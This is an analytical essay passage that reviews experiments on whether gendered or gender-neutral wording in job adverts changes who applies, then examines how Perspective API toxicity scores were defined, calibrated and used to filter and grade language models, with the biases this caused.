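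The model also suggests why tone might matter less than requirements. If masculine wording makes the job seem £200 less attractive, the chance she needs rises from 10% to 10.4%, and few people will have a chance that falls between the two. The £200 is an assumption, of course, and a woman who expected to be miserable there would need much better odds. But a mistake about the requirements can take $P$ from near certainty to nothing. In this invented example the employer's real standard is a test score of 70, and people apply if they think they reach it:

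| Person | Own score | Standard they imagine | Applies if the advert is vague | Applies if the advert states 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75 | 80 | No | Yes |
| Beth | 65 | 80 | No | No |
| Carl | 75 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | 65 | 60 | Yes | No |

The vague advert attracts two men, one of them unqualified, and the clear one attracts a qualified woman and a qualified man. Coffman and colleagues found some support for both parts of this explanation. In jobs associated with men, women rated their own abilities lower than equally able men rated theirs. Women also seemed to expect a higher standard for all applicants than men did.

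They then advertised on the freelance site UpWork, where candidates could apply for an intermediate job or a harder, better-paid expert one. 6% of women applied for the expert job, compared with 22% of qualified men, according to Women's Agenda's *Vague language in job ads push women away, new research shows*. When the advert stated the exact test scores it required, the figure for women rose to 29%. The effects on men were mixed. Coffman and Collis registered a repeat of the experiment on Prolific, another site for paid participants, and got similar results.

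This response is far larger than any that Castilla and Rho saw, although the two figures measure different things (the share of women who apply, and the share of inquiries that come from women). It also comes from a setting where the employer could state its requirements as a test score. A firm that wants good judgement or experience with difficult clients will find that harder to do.

### Natural leaders and good leadership skills

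The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests policies with experiments, compared tone and specific requirements in one trial (Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues, 2022, *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*). It recruited adults who had recently looked for work or expected to soon, and kept 10,468 after removing 704 who reported impossibly long careers. Each person saw one of three versions of a generic advert. The first listed broad skills, such as "good leadership skills". The second included "natural leader" and "very confident communicator", with a word from the 2011 masculine list in every requirement. The third listed specific experience, such as having managed at least two people.

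The masculine version did not widen the gap between men's and women's willingness to apply. Both men and women were more willing to apply for the masculine and broad-skills versions than for the specific one, and the gap between them was, if anything, slightly wider for the specific one. With about 3,500 people per version, this is a much larger randomised test of stereotyped words than Castilla and Rho's. Its weakness is that participants only rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to apply for a job that did not exist.

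Readers also barely noticed the masculine wording. On a seven-point scale, they rated that version less than a tenth of a point more aimed at men than the others. The trial put listed words into every requirement, and those are the words a recruiter using a decoder would remove. The result is therefore relevant even if, as a defender of the opposing view could say, the trial never showed anyone a properly masculine advert. If readers hardly notice a difference when every line contains a listed word, removing a couple from a long advert is unlikely to do much.

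The trial provides less evidence about clarity. Participants did not find the specific version any clearer than the others, perhaps because it was much longer. That version described experience in more detail but gave no minimum, whereas the UpWork advert gave a score.

Nicks and colleagues also tested the popular claim that men apply when they meet 60% of the qualifications and women only when they meet 100%. A journalist had traced the claim to an internal Hewlett Packard report that contained no figures to support it. In the trial, men who said they would apply had on average 52.1% of 70 listed relevant experiences, and women who said so had 55.7%, a difference of two or three items. These figures are averages among people willing to apply rather than minimum requirements, although the trial report describes them as what each sex "needed". The gap in willingness between men and women appeared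 only among people with less relevant experience.

Women rated themselves slightly higher than men did when they considered the requirements one at a time, but lower when they judged their overall fit. Nicks and colleagues therefore suggest prompting applicants to go through the requirements one by one, and telling them how many they can miss. They did not test either idea.

### Objections and replies

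The platform records count inquiries, not applications. A woman who is unsure whether she would fit in might write to the recruiter because the advert worried her, while a confident man applies without asking. Masculine wording could then reduce women's applications without much changing their inquiries. The Mechanical Turk experiment and the British trial partly address this objection, since one measured whether women applied and the other whether they said they would, and neither found that masculine wording put women off in particular. Castilla and Rho can also point out that inquiries show what real job seekers did, unlike ratings of imaginary jobs given for course credit.

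Mechanical Turk workers are a weaker substitute for job seekers because they may want the money and care little about a workplace's culture, particularly for a part-time post. People also do not strongly associate a research assistant's job with men, so women have little reason to fear that they would not belong. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about an engineering firm or a trading floor, where Gaucher and colleagues would expect wording to do most harm.

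If the score counts "competitive salary" as masculine, it is a noisy measure of tone, and noise usually makes a measure's association with anything else look weaker. Tone could therefore matter more than the 0.3% suggests. This helps the theory that wording affects women, but not the companies that sell scores, because a recruiter who edits an advert to satisfy a noisy score will sometimes change the wrong words.

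An average close to zero can also hide real effects. At Uber, the similar increases for men and women hid the loss of some highly skilled women. In experiments in Latin America and Germany, gender-fair forms had no effect on average but raised women's applications in some groups of adverts. Castilla and Rho's average across nearly 300,000 postings might hide similar differences. Their conclusion is about practice, however, and an employer who runs every advert through the same software gets the average effect, unless someone can predict which adverts rewording will affect.

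Coffman and colleagues cite Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2015), who found that job openings put women off more than men when they involved more competition, less certain pay or a more male-typed description. Competition and pay are features of the job, so those results fit the view that content matters more than tone. The effect of the description does not fit that view, and it is hard to reconcile with a claim that framing never matters.

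Deleting two words takes a minute, so the edit could still be worth making for a very small gain, and a large platform that did it everywhere would redirect some inquiries. The stronger complaint is that an employer can improve its score and feel it has dealt with the problem. Castilla told MIT Sloan that job seekers also learn about a firm from sites such as Glassdoor, where staff review their employers, and editing an advert does nothing about a bad review. He suggests recruiting through women's colleges and professional associations. Frank Dobbin, a Harvard sociologist who studies corporate diversity programmes, said that recruitment aimed at women has a "huge effect" on the number of women in management five or ten years later. He gave no figure, and firms that recruit this way may differ from others in ways that also help women get promoted.

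## The view that wording works as a signal while it is rare and credible

Other researchers treat wording as a signal, an observable choice from which readers infer something they cannot see. A job seeker cannot observe how an employer treats women, but she can see whether its advert uses "ingeniero", the masculine Spanish word for engineer, or "ingeniera/o", which covers both sexes. If employers with an inclusive culture choose the second form more often, she can reasonably take it as evidence of such a culture. That evidence is weaker when employers without an inclusive culture also use the form, and she can infer nothing from it if every employer does.

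This view could explain why studies of wording disagree. A change to one employer's adverts might attract more women even if the same change to every advert on a job board would not. The view is awkward for companies that sell rewriting software, since each new customer would make the wording less informative for the others.

### How much a reader should infer

Gorny and colleagues set out the inference as a small model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let $p$ be the share of employers in a field that are inclusive, $\alpha$ the share of inclusive employers that use the gender-fair form, and $\beta$ the share of other employers that use it. A reader who sees the form should then believe that the employer is inclusive with probability

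$$q = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + \beta(1-p)}$$

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 employers are inclusive, and that 60% of these use the gender-inclusive form, compared with 10% of the other 700. Then 180 inclusive employers and 70 others use the form, so a reader who sees it should be 72% confident that the employer is inclusive. Of the 750 employers that use the masculine, 120 (16%) are inclusive.

If a writing tool adds the form to half of those 750 adverts, whatever the employer's culture, the form then appears in 625 adverts, 240 of them from inclusive employers. A reader who sees it should put the chance that the employer is inclusive at only 38%. If the tool adds the form to all 750, the chance falls to 30%, the same as before the reader saw any advert.

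| Masculine adverts converted | Adverts with the form | Belief if the advert has it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 72% | 16% |
| Half | 625 | 38% | 16% |
| All | 1,000 | 30% | (no such adverts) |

In the model, a woman considers a job if her belief that the employer is inclusive reaches a threshold, which depends on the pay, the effort of applying and how much she values an inclusive workplace. A woman who needs to be 50% confident would consider 250 employers at first and none once the tool had converted half the remaining adverts. A woman who needs to be only 25% confident would consider 250 at first, 625 once half had been converted and all 1,000 once every advert had been. Universal rewriting can therefore increase applications, because it raises belief in the employers that had not used the form from 16% to 30%, although it lowers belief in those that had.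 Bans on explicit requests for men could work across a whole job board in a similar way, because they removed a discouraging signal from a minority of adverts.

The calculation assumes that readers know how common the form has become. A reader who has never heard of the tool will still believe the figure is 72% when it is really 38%, so the tool attracts her by misleading her.

### Editing half the adverts on a job board

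Del Carpio and Fujiwara tested the idea on Get on Board, a Latin American job board for the technology sector. A computerised coin flip decided whether staff would edit each of 2,535 new adverts between April and November 2020. The staff preferred genderless wording, such as "una persona dinámica" (a dynamic person) instead of the masculine "dinámico", and otherwise named both sexes. Companies could refuse, but only two of the 1,242 adverts selected for editing dropped out. Applicants did not know about the experiment and would have assumed that each company had chosen its own words.

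On average, editing the adverts made no detectable difference to the share of applicants who were women. That share was 14.6% for unedited adverts, and the estimated effect of editing was −0.1 percentage points. The standard error, the typical random error in the estimate, was 0.69 points, so an average gain of much more than one point is unlikely.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara then looked at whether the effect depended on the other adverts that applicants would have seen alongside each one. The site lists similar job titles together, with the newest first, so they sorted the adverts into 16 groups by title and defined an advert's neighbours as those in the same group posted within three days of it. For example, if an advert for a designer appeared on 25 May, and staff edited three of the seven other designer adverts posted from 22 to 28 May, its share of edited neighbours would be 3/7, or 43%.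 A coin flip decided every edit, so adverts with few edited neighbours should not differ systematically from adverts with many.

The researchers dropped adverts without neighbours or a clear group, which left 2,201. The effects below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adverts, by share of neighbours edited | Average share | Effect on women's share of applicants | Interval |
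|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 20% | +3.7 | 0.8 to 6.6 |
| Middle half | about 50% | −1.6 | −3.4 to 0.2 |
| Highest quarter | about 80% | −0.9 | −3.4 to 1.6 |

A rise of 3.7 percentage points from a base of 14.6% is an increase of about a quarter. It seems to have come from women sending additional applications rather than switching between adverts. Switching should have left unedited adverts with fewer female applicants when many neighbouring adverts were edited, but Del Carpio and Fujiwara found no sign of this. The extra applicants had similar records on the platform to the usual ones.

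"Rare" is relative here. If the estimates are right, gender-neutral Spanish titles stopped having an effect long before most adverts used them. About 11% of unedited adverts already had such a title, and editing raised this to roughly half (most of the rest had English titles). Applicants would therefore have seen one on about 20% of neighbouring adverts in the lowest quarter, and on about 30% in the middle half, where the effect had already gone.

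That conclusion depends on a comparison that may not have been part of the original plan. Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2020), in *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, registered the trial before it started, but the public entry mentions possible differences only by sector or region, not by neighbouring adverts. Researchers who try enough subgroups will usually find one with a significant effect. Two checks make a fluke less likely. An algorithm that searched for the best predictor of differences in the effect ranked the share of neighbouring adverts that had been edited first. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers replaced the real neighbours with similar adverts posted one or two months later, which applicants could not have seen. Still, the positive result comes from about 550 adverts on one site, and nobody has yet repeated the design.

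### What women read into the form

The job board data showed who applied but not why, so Del Carpio and Fujiwara surveyed 546 women who had trained with Laboratoria, a non-profit that prepares Latin American women for technology jobs. Each woman saw two adverts in random order, one with masculine wording and one with gender-neutral wording. The researchers also randomly varied whether the job was remote and whether the advert included a diversity statement. The women knew the adverts were fictitious but expected their answers to influence which real vacancies Laboratoria recommended to them.

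Gender-neutral wording raised the women's stated likelihood of applying by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. It raised their belief that the company had an inclusive culture by 1.3 points, and led them to expect a better work-life balance and more female colleagues. The wording had no clear effect on whether they thought they met the requirements. Like the estate-agent experiment by Gaucher and colleagues, this suggests that wording affects women's views of the workplace more than their views of their own skills.

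The diversity statement also made the company seem more inclusive, but it had almost no effect on how likely the women were to apply. Perhaps they regarded it as boilerplate, since such statements are easy to paste into an advert and many adverts on Get on Board have one.

The effect of gender-neutral wording depended heavily on the order of the adverts. On the first advert, which the women judged without a comparison, the wording had no significant effect on their likelihood of applying (an estimated −0.3 points). On the second, which followed an advert in the other style, the estimate was +1.3 points. This fits the job board result, where the form worked only if it differed from most of its surroundings.

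Del Carpio and Fujiwara argue that the women were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, partly because nobody told them that the survey was about language. This argument is weaker for the second advert, because a woman who has just seen both "desarrollador" and "desarrollador/a" may well guess the topic. However, the women's answers about requirements hardly changed, which suggests that they were not raising every rating.

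Contrast may also explain some very large effects in a larger survey. *What job would you apply to?* reports that gender-inclusive endings made women 43 percentage points more likely to select an advert, and that diversity statements made them 58 points more likely. But participants chose between paired adverts for the same job, so they had little except the wording to choose by. Real vacancies differ in pay, location and duties, so wording would have much less influence.

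### Where beliefs have room to move

The German experiment by Gorny and colleagues tested a different prediction of the signalling view, that the effect depends on what readers already believe about a field. Take the earlier rates of use (60% of inclusive employers and 10% of others) and a woman who considers a job only if she is at least 50% confident that the employer is inclusive:

| Share of employers that are inclusive | Belief after a masculine title | Belief after a gender-fair title | Her decision |
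|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 24% | Considers neither |
| 30% | 16% | 72% | Considers only the gender-fair advert |
| 80% | 64% | 96% | Considers both |

The form of the job title changes her decision only in the middle row. In the first row she is too pessimistic for it to persuade her, and in the last she is already persuaded.

Gorny and colleagues worked with Workwise, a German job platform, from September 2021 to November 2022. They randomly assigned 1,898 full-time adverts either a masculine title such as "Entwickler" (developer) or a gender-fair one such as "Entwickler:in". The titles appeared on the partner sites where Workwise distributes its adverts, and nothing else in the text changed. The sample excluded adverts that employers had already given a gender-fair title. Under the model, the remaining employers were less likely than average to be inclusive, so the gender-fair titles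 made them look somewhat more inclusive to applicants than they were.

In business and management, where women hold 44% of jobs, gender-fair titles raised applications from women by about 2.4 per advert. Gorny and colleagues describe this as an increase of roughly 50%, as the average was 4.9. Women's clicks rose by about 40%, and applications from men did not fall. There was no overall effect in IT, where women hold 16% of jobs, or in marketing and sales, where they hold 54%. The raw estimate for marketing and sales was negative (p = 0.074, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time). Across all three fields, adverts with gender-fair titles averaged 5.13 applications from women and those with masculine titles 5.03, a difference that chance easily explains.

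The 50% estimate is probably too high. It comes from a Tobit model, which treats adverts with no applications as if they had hidden scores below zero. The model's coefficient measures change on that hidden scale, which overstates the change in real applications when many adverts receive none. Nearly 30% of the adverts in this study received none from women. *Online Appendix for The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) also reports a model designed for counts, which implies an increase of about 26%. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

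Gorny and Nieken (2021), in *Gender-Fair Framing of Job Titles*, registered women's share of applicants as the trial's main outcome, rather than the number of applications from women. In the full analysis, that share did not rise significantly even in business and management, partly because men's applications also rose slightly. An employer short of candidates would still welcome the extra applications, but one with a target for the proportion of women might see little progress.

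Gorny and colleagues had planned to analyse the three fields separately, which makes the business result more credible than a subgroup result found afterwards. But they had not predicted which field would show an effect, and the field experiment did not measure what job seekers believed about each field. It is hard to see why beliefs should be open to change in a field where women hold 44% of jobs but settled in one where they hold 54%.

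Gorny and colleagues found some support for their explanation within IT. With the gender-fair title, IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry attracted about 1.9 more applications from women (p = 0.057), while those at IT companies saw no gain. Women may have a less fixed view of an insurer's IT department than of a software firm. But this result comes from a subgroup within a subgroup, and I would not advise a recruiter to rely on it.

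### Does the form reveal anything about the employer?

A signal is credible only if the employers who send it differ from those who do not. Gorny and colleagues examined this with 178 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland with hiring experience. Each designed a job advert and could earn a bonus if a job seeker later applied to it. Of the participants, 67% chose a gender-fair title.

Recruiters with stronger support for gender equality were more likely to choose the gender-fair title, by 14.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of support. Once the analysis accounted for these attitudes, expecting the title to attract women made little further difference, but expecting it to attract men still did, so the choice was partly tactical. As a group, the recruiters expected gender-fair titles to put men off, which had not happened in the field experiment.

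The choice of title therefore carries some information, but probably not much. On these figures, a recruiter whose support for equality is one standard deviation above average would choose the form about 81% of the time, and one equally far below average about 52%. If those were the rates for inclusive and other employers, seeing the form would raise a reader's belief that an employer is inclusive from 30% to only 40%, compared with 72% in the invented example. This is a rough calculation, and a recruiter's own attitudes are an imperfect guide to a firm's culture. If software inserts the form automatically, the title no longer reflects even the recruiter's attitudes.

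Readers may also infer something other than inclusiveness from the wording. *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution* found that Swiss German adverts used gender-inclusive titles more often for middle-class professions than for working-class ones, so these titles may partly indicate the job's status. They can also indicate politics, because gender-neutral language is contested. Buenos Aires banned gender-neutral words in its primary and secondary schools in 2022, and several Brazilian states passed similar laws. Controversy may even make the signal more credible, because employers with traditional views will be reluctant to use wording they dislike.

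*Worker Sorting and Gender-Inclusive Language in Job Ads* (Adrjan, Balgová and colleagues, 2025) is the registration of a study designed to measure such inferences directly. In the planned study, 6,000 people in Germany would choose between pairs of invented vacancies that differed in wages, benefits and language. The researchers would use the wage differences to estimate how much pay people would give up, or demand, to work for an employer that uses non-binary inclusive language. Participants would also say whether they thought such an employer had more women in leadership, offered better benefits, or hired people regardless of their politics. The entry had no results when the researchers last updated it in February 2026.

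### Other explanations for the same results

Masculine wording might affect women even if they infer nothing about the employer from it. Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite older experiments in which people who read "he" or "man" used as a general term thought of men more often than people who read explicitly neutral wording. If an advert for an "ingeniero" affects a woman only by making her picture a man in the job, rewriting it should help regardless of how many other adverts change. On Get on Board, rewriting did not detectably help adverts with many edited neighbours, although the confidence interval includes gains of up to 1.6 points.

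The entrance-exam result mentioned earlier is a reason to keep this explanation open, because candidates had no employer to make inferences about. On that Israeli exam, women improved on quantitative questions but not on verbal ones, so wording may matter most in subjects that people associate with men.

An unusual title may simply catch the eye. This effect would also fade as the form spread, so the results from neighbouring adverts are consistent with both this explanation and signalling. Gorny and colleagues therefore tracked the eye movements of 136 students as they chose from 12 job titles. In business and management, women clicked more often on gender-fair titles but did not look at them measurably more. The researchers conclude that the titles changed what the women thought of the jobs rather than just attracting attention.

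The experiment is too small to provide strong evidence. Only 67 of the students were women, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in gaze, and the evidence for extra clicks in business was marginal (p = 0.064). Women also clicked more on gender-fair titles in IT, where the field experiment had found no overall effect and the model predicts that women would be too pessimistic to respond. Eye movements cannot show whether a woman infers that the firm is inclusive or just feels that the advert is addressed to her.

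### What could change over a longer period

Both field experiments recorded applications for jobs that were open at the time, so they could not detect longer-term effects, such as a woman deciding to train as a programmer after seeing inclusive adverts for several years. In the January 2025 revision of *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* (2023), Del Carpio and Fujiwara wrote that the effects would be negligible if most adverts were gender-neutral. In the February 2026 version, they wrote only that the effects may be negligible, and added that there could be longer-term effects.

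The masculine form could also come to count against an employer. Suppose that every inclusive employer adopted the gender-fair form, along with 80% of the others. Seeing that form would then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that an employer is inclusive only from 30% to 35%, but a masculine title would show for certain that the employer was not inclusive. This could happen only if some employers kept using the masculine form, so it would not happen on a site that converted every advert automatically.

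### From grammar to word lists

Both field experiments changed grammatical forms rather than replacing words like "competitive" with "cooperative", so their results carry over to word lists only in part. A reader of Spanish or German can see that "ingeniera/o" or "Entwickler:in" is a deliberate choice, but stereotyped words are much harder to notice. The students in the 2011 experiments did draw inferences from such words, apparently without being aware of it, but the adverts they read contained far more masculine words than real adverts do.

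Ordinary vocabulary is also a poor guide to an employer's culture. Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023) lists "committed" and "helpful" among the feminine words in Castilla and Rho's study, and "strong" and "determined" among the masculine ones. Almost any employer might use all four. An employer with traditional views might well object to "Entwickler:in", but it has no reason to resist replacing "determined" with "committed". If a signal's credibility depends on some employers being reluctant to send it, edits that satisfy a word list should have very little credibility.

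Gorny and colleagues' data offer a limited test of this view. They used a German word list to count the agentic and communal words, which a decoder would flag, in 1,898 job adverts. Neither count predicted the number of applications from women once they had controlled for other features of the job. This evidence is correlational, and the counts may be too crude to detect a real effect of tone. Still, in the same adverts, a gender-fair title did appear to matter in at least one field.

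*What job would you apply to?* replaced masculine-coded terms for skills with neutral descriptions, which made both women and men about 40 points more likely to choose an advert. If the new wording had mainly signalled a welcome to women, women should have responded more strongly than men. A simpler explanation is that both sexes prefer a clear description of what they would be doing.

Some words on gendered lists also state facts about the job, as Chaturvedi and colleagues found with terms for flexibility and long hours. Such facts should remain useful even if every employer states them, because a job seeker wants to know the hours whatever other firms offer. Consistent with this, remote work in the Laboratoria survey raised women's willingness to apply by 0.8 points on the first advert and about one point on the second, so its appeal depended much less on comparing adverts than the appeal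 of gender-neutral wording did.

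## Do toxicity scores measure harm?

A misleading score for a job advert makes a recruiter do some unnecessary editing. Toxicity scores have influenced whose comments appear under news stories and which web pages language models learn from, so their validity matters more. The most widely used scoring tool is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered free since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026.

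On Rieder and Skop's (2021) account, the harm Jigsaw set out to measure is that harassment stops people from talking. *The fabrics of machine moderation* traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women whom the Gamergate campaign had harassed online. The women described relentless attempts to silence them. Jigsaw also pointed to a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed.

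### A definition and a different instruction

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that will probably make people leave the discussion. To train its toxicity classifier, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, including some from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

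The workers' instructions differed from the public definition by one important word. They described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". As Hartmann and colleagues point out, the definition requires both rudeness and an effect on other people, while the instructions accept either. Four invented comments show the difference:

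| Comment | Rude? | Drives people away? | Toxic by the definition | Toxic by the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get off this site, you moron" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "What a crap penalty" (on a football forum) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Here is part nine of my notes on the semicolon" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The museum opens at ten" | No | No | No | No |

The football comment is the important case in practice, because swearing is common, easy for a classifier to recognise and often harmless.

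The workers also could not see whether anyone had left the discussion. They read each comment without the conversation around it and guessed how strangers would react. People differ a good deal in such guesses. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some disagreement among raters on 85% of comments, including over whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform. Even when all the raters agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

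The assumption that toxic comments make people leave is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which toxic conversations on Twitter drew more replies than others, and an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were hidden. Neither result rules out the harm Jigsaw had in mind, since an argument may continue after its target has left. But both suggest that the same comment can repel some readers and attract others, and a single score for the text cannot represent both effects.

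### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective scores a comment from 0 to 1. Rieder and Skop explain that the score estimates how likely a reader is to see the comment as toxic. It doesn't measure how nasty the comment is, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a serious threat in unusual words.

The number needs care even as a probability. According to documentation from 2017 that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Few forums are that bad. If $s$ is the score and $\pi$ is the share of comments on a forum that are toxic, the chance that a given comment is toxic is

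$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.7 has an 11% chance of being toxic. The chance rises to 32% at 0.9 and 84% at 0.99. These figures assume that toxic and harmless comments on the forum resemble those in Jigsaw's set. Researchers commonly count anything above 0.5 as toxic, but a comment on this forum that scored exactly 0.5 would have a 5% chance of being toxic.

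### Words without a speaker

The first version of the classifier treated a comment as a "bag of words" and ignored word order. Jigsaw later switched to embeddings and neural networks, which can respond to combinations of words. Rieder and Skop describe the result as a kind of statistical "if-then", in which certain words or combinations raise the estimated probability of toxicity. This is much more flexible than a word list, but the classifier still receives only the text, with no information about who wrote it, whom they were addressing or what came before.

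The sentence "He called my sister a parasite and nobody did anything" contains an insult, but the writer is objecting to it. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged such counterspeech as hateful and flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. Perspective also systematically missed hate that depends on background knowledge and contains no obvious abuse. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which the published documentation did not mention, so abuse after that point did not affect the score.

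Some errors came from the training data. Many abusive comments mention the group they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Jigsaw published this result, then added harmless Wikipedia articles that mentioned such groups to the training data. Its researchers chose and tested the additions using a handmade list of 51 identity terms, so the fix depended on a word list. It worked well for the listed terms, but later studies still found that Perspective flagged too much writing by and about LGBTQ people and too much African-American English. In another study, an abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

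Nobody outside Jigsaw can say exactly why these gaps arose. The company did not document who the raters were, and Hartmann and colleagues note that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they call toxic.

### What researchers measured with it

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques, and 83 compared it with other classifiers. The other 140 used it as a measuring tool: 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate language models. Any error in Perspective passed into the findings of these 140 papers.

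Many of these researchers wanted to measure something other than toxicity, such as hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared the scores with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of the American Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program would get 0.33 if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and raised two false alarms for each one it found. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give the same score.

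That is a very poor result, but it counts more against using Perspective to measure political incivility than against using it to moderate comments, because politicians can be uncivil in careful language that no forum moderator would remove. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues similarly found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in journalism, in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*. Researchers have continued to use it for politics. Motte uses the Perspective score as his main measure of offensive language in every tweet that members of Congress posted between June 2017 and December 2022. As a second measure, he had a language model code each tweet by a definition written for politics, which explicitly excludes respectful criticism.

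### The same text with a lower score

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time, often without telling users. Retraining makes sense because slurs and coded insults change. But a researcher who compared a new score with an old one could not tell how much of the difference came from the text.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test whether language models continue a text offensively. Its creators had scored it by September 2020 and chosen 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentences in February 2023, only 5,228 were still in the top quarter. About 10,000 prompts (the opening parts of the sentences) had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232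 from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

The updates affected comparisons between models too. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 language models on toxicity using scores from different dates. Rescoring the same outputs moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. It also lowered the average worst-case toxicity of a detoxification method published a few months earlier from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with a rival's published ones would have mistaken some of the effect of Jigsaw's retraining for an improvement by the new method.

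### Labelling, filtering and grading with one tool

The more serious problem for language models is circularity. Developers used Perspective to label examples of toxic text, remove toxic pages from training data and grade the resulting models, so an error at one stage looks like a success at the next.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 web pages, 100 are abusive. A toxicity tool flags 80 of those, along with 40 harmless pages that mention gay people or use African-American English. A developer deletes all 120 and scores the collection again. The tool now flags none, but 20 abusive pages remain and the 40 harmless ones are gone. A model trained on the remaining pages will tend to avoid the subjects and dialect of the deleted ones, which will improve its score if the developer grades it with the same tool.

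Hartmann and colleagues argue that this happened across the field, as the working definition of toxicity narrowed to one system's threshold. They base this on a reading of the literature and did not measure how much errors grew from stage to stage. Measuring that requires detoxifying a model and asking people what they think of the result.

### What detoxification did to models in 2021

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a small language model on web pages, then trained others on the same pages without those that Perspective had scored above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. They also tried generating up to four outputs and keeping one that a separate classifier rated as safe. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5.

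| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |

Average human ratings of toxicity fell roughly in step with the models' Perspective scores, so optimising against Perspective did reduce what people call toxic.

After strong detoxification, however, raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. This is partly because wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags when toxic text is rarer. Suppose that a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 of them and 18 harmless ones, so 18% of its flags are wrong. If only five are toxic, it flags four of them and about 20 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are wrong. The classifier's error rates are the same in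 both cases, but in the second, a developer who keeps pushing the score down will mostly be removing harmless text.

Some harmless texts that scored highly contained the word "gay". In the model with the strictest training filter, the word appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5. Further optimisation against the score would have taught the model to avoid it.

Filtering had already made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss rose for both but rose more for women. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss rose the most. The loss also rose more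 for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect of mostly white users.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 with other methods. They trained the detoxifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments, not on Perspective's scores, so the problem evidently lay partly in the labels. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With another method at its strongest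 setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

That last figure comes from a model that detoxification had more or less broken, and some of the general decline came from training on comments and testing on tweets. But crowd workers noticed the difference at ordinary settings too. Given the first half of a tweet in African-American English, every detoxified model was more likely than plain GPT-2 to go off topic. For someone who writes in that dialect, the system would have been less offensive but also worse at following what they said.

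Perspective's scores and human ratings disagreed about one effect of dialect. Welbl and colleagues gave their filtered model prompts in both dialects, and Perspective rated the model's replies to African-American English as more toxic. At least one of 25 replies scored above 0.5 for 22% of those prompts, compared with 14% of prompts in the other dialect. Human raters found no such gap, though they read only 100 replies for each dialect.

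### The yardstick in 2025 and 2026

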